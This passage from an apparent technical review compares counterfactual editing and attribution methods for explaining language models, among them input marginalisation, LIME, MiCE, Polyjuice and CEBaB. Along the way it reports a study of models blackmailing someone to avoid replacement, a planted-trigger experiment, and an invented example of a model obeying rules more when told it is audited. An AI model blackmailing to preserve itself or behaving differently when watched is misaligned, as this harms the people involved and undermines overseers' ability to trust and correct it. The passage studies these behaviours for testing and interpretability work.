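| e-SNLI, deleting words | 0.3912 | 0.2506 |
| e-SNLI, replacing words with BERT's | 0.2816 | 0.3328 |

Each measure favours the method that edits text the same way. Plain deletion scores a word by how far confidence falls when the word is cut. A measure that cuts the top-scoring words and records the fall in confidence largely repeats that experiment, which gives plain deletion an advantage. Input marginalisation has the same advantage when the measure replaces words with BERT's guesses. Pham and colleagues found the same pattern when they took the replacement words from RoBERTa, a successor to BERT.

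Their four other measures avoid this problem to varying degrees, and none showed that input marginalisation was better than plain deletion.

Two of the tests involve retraining. Pham and colleagues took the 10%, 20% or 30% of words that each method scored highest in every example and either deleted them or replaced them with BERT's guesses. They then trained new classifiers on the altered examples and measured how much accuracy fell. Deleting the top 10% reduced accuracy from 92.6% to 74.6% when plain deletion had scored the words and to 76.2% when input marginalisation had. That difference was statistically significant (p = 0.037), but the differences in the other five comparisons were not, so the two methods were about equal.

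Plain deletion had a clearer advantage when both methods were compared with the words that people had marked as important. On MultiRC, plain deletion recovered 29% of these words and input marginalisation only 6%. On SST-2, the gap was smaller, and input marginalisation had slightly higher precision.

For the last measure, a sanity check, Pham and colleagues randomised the classifier's final layer, which should change any explanation of its decisions. On SST-2, this changed the sign of 71% of the scores from plain deletion and 62% of those from input marginalisation.

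One reason for these results is that deleting a single word reduces accuracy only slightly, by 3.5 percentage points on SST-2 and 1.1 points on MultiRC, compared with 2.2 and 0.2 points for BERT's replacements. However, accuracy doesn't reflect changes in confidence that leave the classifier's answer the same, such as the drop of 0.089 in the comma example.

### Words that the context gives away

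A deeper fault of input marginalisation is that when the masked word is easy to predict, the average mostly reflects the classifier's output on the original sentence. A better masked model would make this worse. One SST-2 review calls a movie "a good stepping stone for director Sprecher". With "stepping" masked, BERT gives a probability of 0.9793 to "stepping", 0.0050 to "rolling" and 0.0021 to "casting", so the original sentence gets almost 98% of the weight in the average.

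Let q be the probability that BERT gives the original word, and let f_other be the classifier's average probability over all the other candidates, weighted by how likely BERT finds them. Then

f(x) − E = (1 − q) · (f(x) − f_other)

The second factor measures how much the classifier's answer changes when the word is different, which is what a tester wants to know. The factor 1 − q depends only on BERT. For "stepping" it is 0.0207, so averaging can lower the probability by at most about 2% of its value, however much the classifier relies on the word.

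The log-odds scale can make the score larger, but only when the classifier is very confident. Suppose the classifier depends entirely on "stepping" and gives the review a probability of 0.1 with any other word in its place. If its probability with "stepping" is 0.70, the average is 0.688 and the attribution is 0.08. If its probability is 0.99, the average is 0.972 and the attribution is 1.5. Comparing the original directly with a sentence that contains a different word would give attributions of 4.4 and 9.8, respectively.

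Pham and colleagues found that BERT's top guess for a masked token was the original word 49% of the time in SST-2, 59% in e-SNLI and 65% in MultiRC. When the guess was right, its average probability was between 0.81 and 0.86. BERT also often guessed the words that people had marked as important, matching 41%, 43% and 69% of them in the same three datasets, respectively.

This casts doubt on some of the original evidence for the method. Kim and colleagues considered it a success that neutral words scored 0.053 on average, against 0.175 with the padding symbol. But many neutral words are easy to guess, so their scores would be low even if the classifier used them. Kim and colleagues also reported that further training BERT on movie reviews reduced the score of "film" from 0.256 to 0.007, which they took as a sign of more accurate attributions. But this training also makes BERT better at guessing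 "film", which lowers the score by itself.

A near-zero score means that the word adds little to what the rest of the text already implies, though the classifier may still use the word.

Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, encountered the same effect without a masked model. They studied eight small language models, of 137 million to 1.7 billion parameters, on seven prompts. To average over a prompt token, they applied Bayes' rule to the model's own next-token probabilities to calculate how likely each alternative was, given the text on both sides. Their score is the logarithm of the ratio of the response's probability with the original token to its average probability over all tokens in that position. If the original token has probability q, the average is at least q times the response's probability with that token. The score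 therefore cannot exceed log(1/q), which is about 0.02 for a token as predictable as "stepping".

Most of the near-zero scores in Shilpika and colleagues' results did belong to tokens that were easy to guess from context. The researchers interpret this as a sign that training has converged, because a well-trained model should be able to infer such tokens. That may be so, but the formula also forces these scores towards zero, whatever role the token plays in producing the response.

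### Replacing many words at once

BERT's replacements were more useful in LIME, a widely used attribution method. LIME creates many versions of a text, each with about half of its words removed at random, then runs the classifier on all of them and fits a simple linear model to estimate each word's contribution. These deletions do far more damage than removing a single word. Pham and colleagues found that they reduced accuracy by 16 points on SST-2 and 26 points on e-SNLI.

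They made a version of LIME that fills every gap with BERT's top guess and compared it with the original on SST-2. Under the retraining measures, the BERT version chose more informative words in all nine comparisons. For example, after they deleted the top 30% of words, new classifiers reached 70.8% accuracy with the BERT version's choices and 77.5% with ordinary LIME's. When they replaced those words with BERT's instead of deleting them, the difference almost disappeared (70.5% against 70.6%).

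Using BERT's fills did not improve agreement with human annotations. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.557 with the fills and 0.568 without them. Neither retraining nor agreement with annotations can establish which version better describes the original classifier, because retraining shows which words are informative for a new classifier and annotations show which words people consider important.

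Still, the results suggest that infilling helps most when an edit removes a lot of text. A large gap damages the text more if left empty, and it gives the masked model less context for guessing the original words. Edits to prompts often remove a sentence or more, so they may benefit more from infilling than the single-word edits Kim and colleagues studied.

### Making the fill differ

The fill has to differ from the original in the feature being tested, however large the gap is, because every fill that restores the feature makes the estimated effect smaller.

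In the invented audit example, the rates of rule-breaking were 11% with the audit line and 20% without it. Suppose a later mention of "the audit team" leads the edit model to write a new audit notice in 70% of the fills. If these notices work as well as the original, the refilled prompts produce a rate of 0.7 × 11% + 0.3 × 20% = 13.7%. The apparent effect is then 2.7 points instead of 9. With 200 runs per version, 2.7 points is less than one standard error, so the tester would probably conclude that the audit line has no effect.

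Discarding such fills before running the target model avoids this dilution. Pham and colleagues considered a similar fix, leaving the original word out of the average, but objected that the remaining candidates can be so improbable that the text becomes unnatural again. For example, "rolling stone" and "casting stone" are poor substitutes for "stepping stone". The objection is weaker for a sentence-length gap, which usually has many more plausible fills. But if the rest of the prompt assumes that an audit will happen, any fill that leaves out the audit will clash with it. The tester then also has to change the parts of the prompt that assume the audit, since the target model could infer it from them.

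Another solution is to tell the edit model what to change. In *LIME-LLM*, Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 fill LIME's gaps while keeping every other word unchanged. Half of the fills were meant to preserve the classifier's label and half to reverse it. They found that language models often use a fluent near-synonym instead of making a real change, replacing "terrible" with "poor" rather than "great". Their prompt therefore forbade synonyms for important words when the label was supposed to change.

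On movie reviews, the scores separated the words that people had marked as important from the rest with an AUC of 0.681, where 0.5 is chance. Letting a language model freely paraphrase the whole text scored 0.439. But the classifiers were again BERT-base models, and there were only 50 test texts per dataset. The prompt also requests fills that reverse the label, and the method is more likely to mask words that already seem important. Some of the agreement with human annotators may therefore reflect Claude's judgement of which words matter. A safety tester should specify the change in the feature ("no mention of audits") and leave the expected behaviour out of the instruction.

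Fills that restore the feature can still be useful as a control. *Compared to What?* (2026) recommends comparing the effect of a targeted edit with that of harmless edits, because models react to almost any change in wording. Its main control is a paraphrase that keeps the meaning and changes a similar share of the tokens. The discarded fills give a tester a similar control. If the removed text was an audit notice, fills that contain a new notice show how much the behaviour changes when only the wording does, while fills without one show the combined effect of changing the wording and removing the notice.

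### Tests on large language models

Most of this evidence comes from small classifiers trained for one task, and it may not carry over to the general assistants that safety testers study, which write free text. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) reports that classifiers fine-tuned for a task coped well with damaged input however the words were removed, but that Gemma-it, an off-the-shelf assistant, behaved differently. Deleting words may therefore be less harmless in a prompt than it was in Pham and colleagues' experiments. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) recommends training the model on damaged inputs so that they are no longer unfamiliar, but this does not suit safety testing because the retrained model is no longer the one the tester wanted to study.

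*ReAGent* (Zhao and Shan, 2024) extended masked-model replacement to text generators. It repeatedly replaces a random 30% of the context with RoBERTa's predictions and records how much less likely the next token becomes. Zhao and Shan reported more faithful attributions than seven other methods on six GPT and OPT models with up to 6.7 billion parameters. They measured faithfulness with a different kind of edit from the method's own, keeping or blanking out each token with a probability that depends on its score. But *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) found a different bias in such measures. A method that gives higher scores on average keeps more of the text, which can improve its result even if it ranks the words no better. Huang and Chan correct for this by making every method keep the same expected share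 of the text.

The closest comparison on newer models is in Walker and Ewetz (2025), *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, which used Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. It compared ReAGent, using a masked model suited to longer gaps, with a method that replaces whole sentences of the prompt with end-of-sequence symbols. Without the paper's attribution graphs, each method won eight of the sixteen faithfulness comparisons in the main results, and no difference was larger than 0.03. The faithfulness measure also replaced sentences with end-of-sequence symbols, so it probably favoured the sentence-replacement method.

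Walker and Ewetz also used a measure that involves no editing. They inserted irrelevant sentences into math problems and checked whether the attributions covered all the original sentences. ReAGent did slightly better on all four models, with coverage of 0.20 to 0.31 against 0.19 to 0.26. However, a third method, which used end-of-sequence symbols and a different measure of the change in output, scored 0.37 to 0.44. In this test, how the change in output was measured mattered more than how the gap was filled.

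Removed content can also return when researchers edit a model's reasoning, the text it writes before its answer. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) removed one sentence at a time from solutions to math problems and had the model continue from that point 100 times. The model generated text left to right rather than infilling, but the new sentence still often meant the same as the old one. They therefore counted only continuations that began with a sufficiently different sentence, and warned that the estimates become noisy when fewer than about ten remain.

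In *Thought Branches* (2025), Macar, Bogdan and colleagues applied a stricter measure of importance to a scenario in which models blackmail someone to avoid being replaced. A removed idea often came back later in the reasoning, so the stricter measure used only continuations in which it stayed absent. All types of sentence looked about equally important under the original measure, but under the stricter one, sentences that planned the blackmail stood out and statements of self-preservation had almost no effect.

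The filter partly produces the result for planning sentences, because a continuation that never returns to a blackmail plan is unlikely to end in blackmail. Selecting for the missing idea therefore also selects for the outcome. The near-zero result for self-preservation is harder to explain this way.

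## Refilling masked spans until a decision flips in MiCE and Polyjuice

Some methods deliberately select edits by their outcome. They keep refilling parts of a text until a classifier's output changes, then present the successful edit as an explanation. *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)* (Ross, Marasović and Peters, 2020) introduced one such method, with edits designed to answer contrastive questions, such as why a classifier labeled a review positive rather than negative.

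The survey *Interpretation of Black Box NLP Models* (2022) states that edits like these let researchers estimate causal effects. Ross and colleagues were more cautious and left the question of how to derive causal relationships from their edits to future work.

### How MiCE finds an edit

MiCE needs two models: the classifier under study, which in the paper is a version of RoBERTa, and an editor, which is the smaller "base" version of T5. The editor first has to learn which words go with which label. For each training text, the program measures how sensitive the classifier's score is to each token:

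gᵢ = ‖∂z_y / ∂eᵢ‖₁

Here z_y is the classifier's raw score for label y, and eᵢ is the vector that represents token i inside the classifier. The program masks the 20% to 55% of tokens with the highest gᵢ and puts the label in front of the text. T5 then learns to restore the masked tokens.

To edit a new text, MiCE ranks its tokens in the same way, masks a share of them, adds the opposite label at the front and uses T5 to generate 15 versions. It uses binary search to look for the smallest share, between 0% and 55%, that flips the classifier's prediction. If nothing flips it, MiCE edits the three closest versions again, for at most three rounds in total. With four shares per search, the first round produces up to 4 × 15 = 60 candidates and each later round up to 3 × 4 × 15 = 180, so MiCE may try up to 420 candidates for one text. It also needs the classifier's gradients, which outside testers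 cannot get for closed models.

Ross and colleagues tested MiCE on IMDB movie reviews, on newsgroup posts sorted into six topics, and on RACE, a set of multiple-choice reading questions. They also trained editors on randomly masked spans, to see whether the gradients helped:

| Dataset and training masks | Flip rate | Edit size | Fluency ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, gradient | 100% | 0.173 | 0.981 |
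| IMDB, random | 100% | 0.257 | 0.958 |
| Newsgroups, gradient | 99.2% | 0.261 | 0.968 |
| Newsgroups, random | 96.8% | 0.378 | 0.928 |
| RACE, gradient | 91.5% | 0.331 | 0.981 |
| RACE, random | 79.9% | 0.440 | 0.953 |

Edit size is the number of words inserted, deleted or replaced, divided by the length of the original. The fluency ratio compares a masked language model's loss on the edited text with its loss on the original, and a ratio of 1 means the losses are equal. Gradient masking did better throughout, except on IMDB, where both kinds of editor flipped the decision on every review.

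All the fluency ratios are below 1, so by this measure the edits read more naturally than the originals. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the editor and the masked model used to measure fluency are both T5-base. An editor built on T5 probably writes text to which T5 assigns high probability.

The flip rates depend on the search at least as much as on the editor. If each candidate independently had a 1% chance of flipping the prediction, at least one of 420 would flip it 98.5% of the time. When Ross and colleagues gave the editor no labels at either stage, MiCE still flipped the prediction for 99.4% of the IMDB reviews. The labels mainly reduced the size of the edits, from 0.369 to 0.173.

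### What the edits revealed about the classifiers

One IMDB review praises a film's "outstanding acting abilities" and ends with the rating 7/10. MiCE changed the rating to 4/10, and the classifier's prediction went from positive to negative, although the rest of the review still praised the film.

To check whether this pattern was general, Ross and colleagues looked at 902 edits that changed at most 5% of a text. When MiCE edited reviews to make the prediction negative, the tokens it removed most often, relative to their frequency, included "10/10", "8/10" and "7/10". The classifier had evidently learned to use ratings. The count doesn't show how much a rating matters in an ordinary review, because it covers only reviews that a small edit could flip.

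A second experiment resembles the search for a planted trigger. Ross and colleagues altered the RACE training data so that in 10% of it the phrase "It is interesting to note that" came just before the sentence containing the correct answer. A classifier trained on this data scored 84% on the test, the same as the ordinary classifier, so the test score did not reveal the alteration. But 17.2% of MiCE's edits against it contained the phrase. Deleting words could not have revealed this, since the phrase was absent from the texts before MiCE inserted it. But the paper gives no comparable figure for the ordinary classifier. If the editor was also trained on the altered data, it would sometimes have written the phrase regardless of which classifier it was editing against.

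### Polyjuice, which writes edits without consulting the classifier

In *Polyjuice*, Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues (2021) separated writing edits from choosing among them. They fine-tuned GPT-2, an early left-to-right model from OpenAI, on 186,451 pairs of similar sentences. The user supplies a sentence and can specify the type of change with one of eight control codes, such as "negation", "quantifier", "insert" or "delete". The user can also blank out the words to replace.

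Polyjuice might change "It is great for kids" to "It is not great for children" when given the code for negation and blanks before "great" and in place of "kids". Its GPT-2 model receives both the original sentence and the blanked version before filling the blanks one after another, so it can use the text that follows each blank. If the user marks no blanks, Polyjuice places them itself and can replace the whole sentence.

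The codes help steer what goes into a gap. Models without codes filled the gap before "great" with "also" or "fun and" instead of "not". Crowd workers judged that a native speaker had likely written between 76% and 86% of Polyjuice's sentences, depending on the dataset. *TIGTEC* (2023) notes as a drawback that Polyjuice has to learn from existing pairs of originals and edits, which many tasks lack.

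Polyjuice generates edits without using the classifier, so many of them leave the prediction unchanged. Wu and colleagues consider these edits just as important as flips. In one of their examples, a sentiment classifier still labeled a sentence positive after "great for kids" became "great for no one". A search that stops only at flips would have discarded this clear mistake. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) notes that the edits depend on the classifier only if the user then keeps those that change its prediction most.

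Keeping all the edits also lets researchers count how often a type of change alters the classifier's answer. Wu and colleagues took 895 sentence pairs that a classifier had correctly labelled neutral, meaning that the first sentence neither implies nor contradicts the second, and used Polyjuice to negate the second sentence. Adding "not" or "n't" changed the answer to "contradiction" about 43% of the time, while replacing a word such as "the" with "no" did so 92.8% of the time. These rates are close to average effects, but they are not directly comparable, because the two kinds of negation occurred in different sentences, and some of the new answers were correct.

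### Generated edits in a fairness test

Fryer, Axelrod and colleagues (2022), in *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing*, compared Polyjuice with three other ways of removing every reference to a minority group from real comments while preserving the rest. They needed the edited comments to test whether Perspective API, a widely used toxicity classifier, rates harmless comments as more toxic when they mention a minority.

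Researchers used four methods to edit 200 non-toxic comments about Islam. The first deleted any words that were on a keyword list, and the second replaced them with Christian equivalents. The third used Polyjuice to make 16 attempts per comment, eight of them with the keywords blanked out. The fourth used LaMDA, a Google chat model with 137 billion parameters, to rewrite each comment up to 16 times, following instructions such as "make this not about Muslims". For each comment, automatic filters picked the best Polyjuice attempt and the best LaMDA attempt.

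Three of the researchers rated the edits without knowing which method had produced them. They called an edit good if it was fluent, no longer referred to Islam, deserved the same toxicity label and kept roughly the original meaning. They gave the top score for meaning only to edits that removed the reference without adding anything or making needless changes.

| Method | Fluent | Reference removed | Good | Good, with top score for meaning |
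|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword deletion | 46.6% | 87.6% | 33.0% | 33.0% |
| Keyword substitution | 96.5% | 88.7% | 84.5% | 0.0% |
| Polyjuice | 71.2% | 15.4% | 10.5% | 2.5% |
| Prompted LaMDA | 95.7% | 71.1% | 62.3% | 14.1% |

Polyjuice usually failed to remove the reference. One comment called it shocking that an article never mentioned "islam", "islamic" or "Muslim". Polyjuice changed "Shocking" to "Waving" and "Muslim" to "islandic", but left "islam" and "islamic" unchanged.

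This comparison of infilling and rewriting was unfair because LaMDA was far larger than Polyjuice and also received a description of the feature to remove. Polyjuice has no control code for a topic, so its input could specify where to write but not what to avoid. A large infilling model given the same instruction as LaMDA might have done much better.

LaMDA also made off-target changes in its rewrites. One commenter argued that headscarves are a cultural choice, since otherwise no Muslim woman would go without one. LaMDA changed the headscarves to yarmulkes and the Muslim woman to a Jewish man, so the edit altered gender as well as religion. It also made an unrequested correction elsewhere in the comment by inserting a missing "a".

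Substitution did best partly because it works well on text about Islam. On smaller samples about Judaism, transgender people and other sexual minorities, between 35% and 50% of substitutions were good, about the same as for LaMDA. For instance, the substitute "cisgender athletes" still alludes to the debate about transgender athletes.

The choice of method also affected the estimated bias. Among good edits, the average toxicity score fell by 0.08 after substitution, 0.15 after LaMDA's rewrites and 0.17 after deletion. Replacing Islam with Christianity is a different change from removing religion altogether, and Fryer and colleagues suspect that the classifier treats all religious references as somewhat toxic. The averages also cover different sets of comments, because deletion produced a good edit for only a third of the comments.

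### Later methods, from classifiers to prompts

McAleese and Keane (2024), in *A Comparative Analysis of Counterfactual Explanation Methods for Text Classifiers*, compared five methods on BERT classifiers, though MiCE was not among them. They used 1,000 texts each from SST-2 and from QNLI, where the classifier decides whether a sentence answers a question. Similarity is 1 when an edit changes nothing, and lower perplexity means more natural text. Each cell gives SST-2 first, then QNLI:

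| Method | How it edits | Flip rate | Similarity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotFlip | Swaps tokens using gradients | 0.63 / 0.88 | 0.86 / 0.92 | 653 / 132 |
| CLOSS | Picks among BERT's fills using gradients | 0.96 / 0.99 | 0.75 / 0.95 | 489 / 102 |
| Polyjuice | Fills gaps with GPT-2 | 0.35 / 0.39 | 0.53 / 0.69 | 139 / 80 |
| FIZLE-naive | Rewrites with GPT-4 Turbo | 0.88 / 0.42 | 0.70 / 0.77 | 277 / 69 |
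| FIZLE-guided | Lists key words, then rewrites | 0.85 / 0.26 | 0.72 / 0.85 | 312 / 80 |

CLOSS is the closest of these to MiCE because it combines a masked model with the classifier's gradients. It beat HotFlip on both flip rate and perplexity, which suggests that a gradient search can be limited to plausible words without becoming less effective. Polyjuice's low perplexity on SST-2 is less impressive because it replaced so much of the text. Nguyen and Seifert (2024) found a similar pattern in *CEval*, a benchmark that does include MiCE. The methods that did best on measures such as flip rate often wrote worse text, while simply prompted language models wrote better text but did worse on those measures.

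For a causal test, however, a low flip rate is not necessarily a fault. If an edit changes the intended feature and the answer stays the same, this is evidence that the feature matters little in that text. None of the three measures shows whether an edit changed one feature or several. *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* (2026) still describes flip rate as the primary measure of such edits.

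Goethals and colleagues extended the search for decision flips from classifiers to prompts. Their method replaces words or sentences with underscores, so it deletes text instead of infilling it. They suggest that replacement text might make the edits more natural, and cite Kim and colleagues' input marginalisation as an example. They also mention diffusion models, but to reduce the computation the search needs, not to generate edits.

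Two of their follow-up tests show that a flip can be a poor guide to the effects of other edits to the same words. In the first, they searched story prompts for the sentences responsible for negative output, then had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase those sentences. The average negative-sentiment score fell from 0.39 to 0.28, but it fell to 0.31 when they paraphrased the same number of randomly chosen sentences. Random selection therefore achieved most of the drop, although it included a sentence found by the search in 31.6% of cases.

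The second test concerned toxic output. New prompts built around five words from the explanations produced toxic text 3.0% of the time, compared with 2.3% for prompts built around five words drawn from any part of the most toxic prompts. With 100 prompts of each kind, that difference could easily be due to chance.

In a generative model, an apparent flip can also result from random variation. One prompt led OLMo to write toxic text in 6 of 100 runs, and a word counted as an explanation if hiding it brought that number below 5. If the true rate was 6%, hiding a word with no effect would meet this threshold 28% of the time. Hiding any one of the five words reported for this prompt reduced the number to 0 or 1, which is harder to attribute to chance.

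### What a flip can prove

A classifier gives the same answer each time it processes the same text, so a flip proves that the edit's changes were together enough to change the answer for that text. When the edit is as small as changing a rating from 7/10 to 4/10, this is a precise finding about one review.

Most of MiCE's edits are much larger. In another review, MiCE changed a film's "joyous, romantic" scenes to "torturous, incoherent" ones, changed the man watching them from "weeping" to "suffering", and turned advice to watch the film again into advice to skip it. The classifier's prediction flipped to negative, but the edit changed the film's mood, its coherence and the reviewer's recommendation together.

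This is because MiCE trains its editor, T5, to write whatever words tend to accompany a label, and negative reviews tend to criticize several things. In *CoBe*, Raghavan, Hwang and colleagues distinguish this kind of associational generation, which writes text that usually co-occurs with a new condition, from counterfactual editing, which requires understanding what the condition would change. Rewriting has the same problem when the model knows the desired label. In an example from *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), a model has to make minimal changes to a negative review that calls a film dull, predictable and unengaging. The model's version calls the film "engaging, enjoyable, and pleasantly surprising", reversing all three criticisms.

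Making edits smaller does not fully solve this. Fryer and colleagues point out that a long text may need several edits to remove every reference to a group, so the smallest edit may leave the feature partly in place. MiCE also does not guarantee the smallest edit. Part of an edit might have been enough to flip the answer, and Ross and colleagues write that ruling this out would take too much computation. A tester can undo the changes one at a time, which is easier after infilling because the replaced spans are already known. But changes can work together, and ten replaced spans have 1,024 possible combinations to test.

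A flip also does not prove that the edited words were necessary. On 76 reviews where human edits also flipped the classifier, MiCE changed only about 30% of the words that people had changed, so the same answer could apparently flip for different reasons.

Flips are also a poor measure of a feature's average effect, because they depend on how close each text was to the threshold. Suppose a classifier labels a review positive when the probability of that label is above 0.5, and lowering the rating reduces this probability by 0.04 in every review. Only reviews that start between 0.50 and 0.54 will flip, but a search that reports only those will make the rating look decisive. Another feature might reduce the probability from 0.99 to 0.55, an effect eleven times as large, without flipping the label.

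To estimate the effect of ratings, a tester would have to choose the edit in advance ("lower the rating by three points and change nothing else"), apply it to fresh reviews and average over all of them, including those where the decision does not flip. As with *LIME-LLM*, the instruction to the infiller should leave out the desired answer. In the invented audit example, an infiller told to make the customer-service model obey its refund rule might write "Refunds above the limit are forbidden, and this session will be audited." The model might then break the rule less often, but the reason could be the repeated prohibition rather than the mention of an audit.

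## Human-written edits as an answer key in CEBaB

To judge how far to trust an edit model, a tester needs some cases in which a feature's effect is already known, at least roughly. Fluency, similarity and flip rate are not enough, because none of them compares the estimated effect with a correct one. Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) built a collection of such cases, *CEBaB*, by paying people to write the edits.

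CEBaB started with 2,299 reviews of 1,084 restaurants from the booking site OpenTable. Workers rewrote each review as it would have read if one aspect of the visit (food, service, ambiance or noise) had been different and everything else the same. The goal was to make the review positive or negative about that aspect, or to remove any opinion of it ("unknown"). This produced 15,089 texts, including the originals. Five other people labelled the aspect in each edited text, and five rated the whole text from one to five stars. In 99% of the edits, the majority label matched the goal.

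The ratings show how much each aspect matters to human readers, and the same edits show how much it matters to a model. Abraham and colleagues trained a BERT classifier to predict the star rating and measured the average change, in stars, when an aspect went from negative to positive:

| Aspect | Human ratings | BERT's predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.84 | 1.90 |
| Service | 0.98 | 1.42 |
| Ambiance | 0.93 | 1.27 |
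| Noise | 0.72 | 0.75 |

The aspects rank in the same order for BERT as for people, but service has about a 45% larger effect on BERT. The two averages may cover different sets of reviews. A method for explaining BERT should report 1.42 for service, the effect on the model, even though 0.98 is closer to what human readers think.

### The effect for one review

Let x be a review, x′ its human-edited version, and f the target model's output, which here is a list of five probabilities, one per star rating. The individual causal concept effect is the change in f that would follow if one aspect of the visit had been different and the rest the same. Abraham and colleagues estimate it as

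f(x′) − f(x)

An explanation method produces its own estimate for the same review and the same change. Its error is the distance between the two estimates, averaged over all pairs in the test set.

One original review in CEBaB reads "The food was average, but the service was terrible." Three of the five labellers took "average" as negative. A worker who had to make the food positive changed "average" to "above average", and the majority rating rose from 2 stars to 3. Suppose that an edit model writes "The food was delicious, but the service was terrible" instead, and that a classifier gives these invented probabilities:

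| | 1 star | 2 stars | 3 stars | 4 stars | 5 stars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Human edit | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Model's edit | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Effect, human edit | −0.20 | −0.20 | +0.30 | +0.08 | +0.02 |
| Effect, model's edit | −0.25 | −0.30 | +0.30 | +0.21 | +0.04 |

CEBaB uses three distances. The Euclidean distance between the last two rows is 0.17. The cosine distance compares only their direction, and at 0.04 it is close to zero, so the model's edit moves the probabilities in nearly the right direction. The third distance compares only their size. The lengths of the two rows are 0.42 and 0.54, a difference of 0.12, so the model's edit overstates the effect, because "delicious" is higher praise than "above average". Both edits carry out the instruction, but the scoring treats the human one as correct.

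### Simple baselines against explanation methods

None of the methods in the original comparison edits text. Most of them look for the aspect inside the target model, and the rest compare reviews that already exist. These are their errors in explaining the BERT classifier, where lower is better:

| Method | How it estimates the effect | Euclidean | Direction | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled review | Takes a real review with the desired aspect labels | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.44 |
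| S-Learner | Predicts the output from the four aspect labels | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| CONEXP | Compares average outputs for the two aspect values | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| INLP | Erases the aspect from the model's representation | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| CausaLM | Retrains the model to ignore the aspect | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| TCAV | Measures sensitivity along the aspect's internal direction | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
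| ConceptSHAP | Divides credit among the aspects | 1.25 | 1.11 | 0.56 |
| Random guess | Subtracts two random outputs | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.67 |

The sampled review, meant as a naive baseline, came first on size and nearly tied with INLP on direction. S-Learner, a logistic regression, came first on Euclidean distance. TCAV and ConceptSHAP did no better than random guessing on direction.

This is weaker evidence against looking inside models than it seems. The sampling baseline and S-Learner use the direction of the edit, such as whether the food is supposed to get better or worse, and predicted labels for all four aspects. TCAV, ConceptSHAP, INLP and CausaLM use neither, and the last two can only estimate the effect of removing an aspect. Even the best methods did poorly, with a Euclidean error of 0.74, not far below the 0.94 from random guessing.

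### Model-written edits against matching

Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Explanations of Black-Box NLP Models Using LLM-Generated Counterfactuals*, used the same answer key to test generated edits. They asked ChatGPT to change one aspect of a review and keep the others fixed, giving it either no examples or three. They also fine-tuned a small T5 model on pairs of original reviews and human edits from CEBaB's training set. The T5 model in MiCE fills gaps in a text, but they do not describe theirs as doing so.

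The alternative was matching, which means finding an existing review that resembles the original but has the desired value for the aspect. Gat and colleagues trained a text encoder to place a review close to ChatGPT's edits of the right aspect and to real reviews with suitable labels, and far from edits of the wrong aspect. They then used the encoder to choose among roughly 730 real reviews.

The target models were three fine-tuned classifiers (DistilBERT, BERT and RoBERTa) and two Llama 2 chat models that received only an instruction. The table averages the three distances over all five models and 24 kinds of change:

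| Source of the changed text | One text | Average of ten |
|---|---|---|
| T5 trained on human edits | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| ChatGPT, three examples | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| ChatGPT, no examples | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Trained matching | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| Random review with the desired labels | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| Random review with the desired value for one aspect | 0.66 | 0.54 |

Generated edits had just over half the error of the best matching method. A matched review agrees with the original on the listed aspects but describes a different meal in a different writer's words, and these differences also affect the target model's output. The shortage of similar texts explains much of the gap. When Gat and colleagues added the human edits themselves to the pool, the trained encoder usually selected them, and its error fell to 0.09. Matching is also much faster, taking 0.03 seconds per review against about 2.5 for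 ChatGPT.

T5's narrow lead over ChatGPT may come from learning to isolate an aspect better or from learning how CEBaB's workers tend to phrase their edits. The scoring rewards both equally.

### Why ignoring confounders can reverse a ranking

Gat and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for edits. They call a method order-faithful if, on average, it ranks one change above another exactly when the first has the larger true effect. This requirement is modest, because the method can get the size of every effect wrong as long as the order is right.

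Suppose a classifier's rating depends on food and service but not on noise. It predicts 4 stars for good food and 2 for bad, and friendly service adds half a star. Suppose also that 90% of quiet restaurants have good food but only 30% of noisy ones do. Leaving service aside, the average predicted rating is 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 2 = 3.8 stars for quiet restaurants and 0.3 × 4 + 0.7 × 2 = 2.6 for noisy ones. A method that compares these averages estimates the effect of noise as 1.2 stars and ranks it above service. Editing only the remark about noise leaves the prediction unchanged, so this method correctly estimates the effect as zero.

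Here the method could have avoided the mistake by taking food into account. The theorem covers confounders that nobody has recorded, and it applies to any method that uses only the texts, the model's outputs and the value of the concept under study. Gat and colleagues prove that one can construct a second situation, with a hidden confounder and a different model, that produces the same data but reverses the order of two true effects. The method gives the same ranking in both situations, so it must be wrong in one of them.

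A short proof shows that edits avoid this problem. The target model's output on the edited text equals its output on the true counterfactual text plus an error ε. If ε averages zero, the average estimated effect over many edits equals the true average effect, so the effects are ranked in the right order.

But the result depends heavily on that assumption, and off-target changes often lean in one direction, as when a model tidies up every text it rewrites. Suppose the true effects of service and ambiance are 0.5 and 0.4 stars, and the edit model consistently exaggerates changes to ambiance, adding 0.2 stars to its measured effect. The tester will then rank ambiance first, at 0.6 stars, however many edits they average. Reber and colleagues' *RATE* uses a second rewrite to cancel errors of this kind.

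Gat and colleagues' results suggest that such errors are common. If ChatGPT's errors had been independent across edits, averaging ten edits would have cut them by about two thirds (1 − 1/√10), but they fell by less than a tenth. Most of the error must therefore be shared by all ten edits or come from the human edit they were compared with.

### Errors in the human edits

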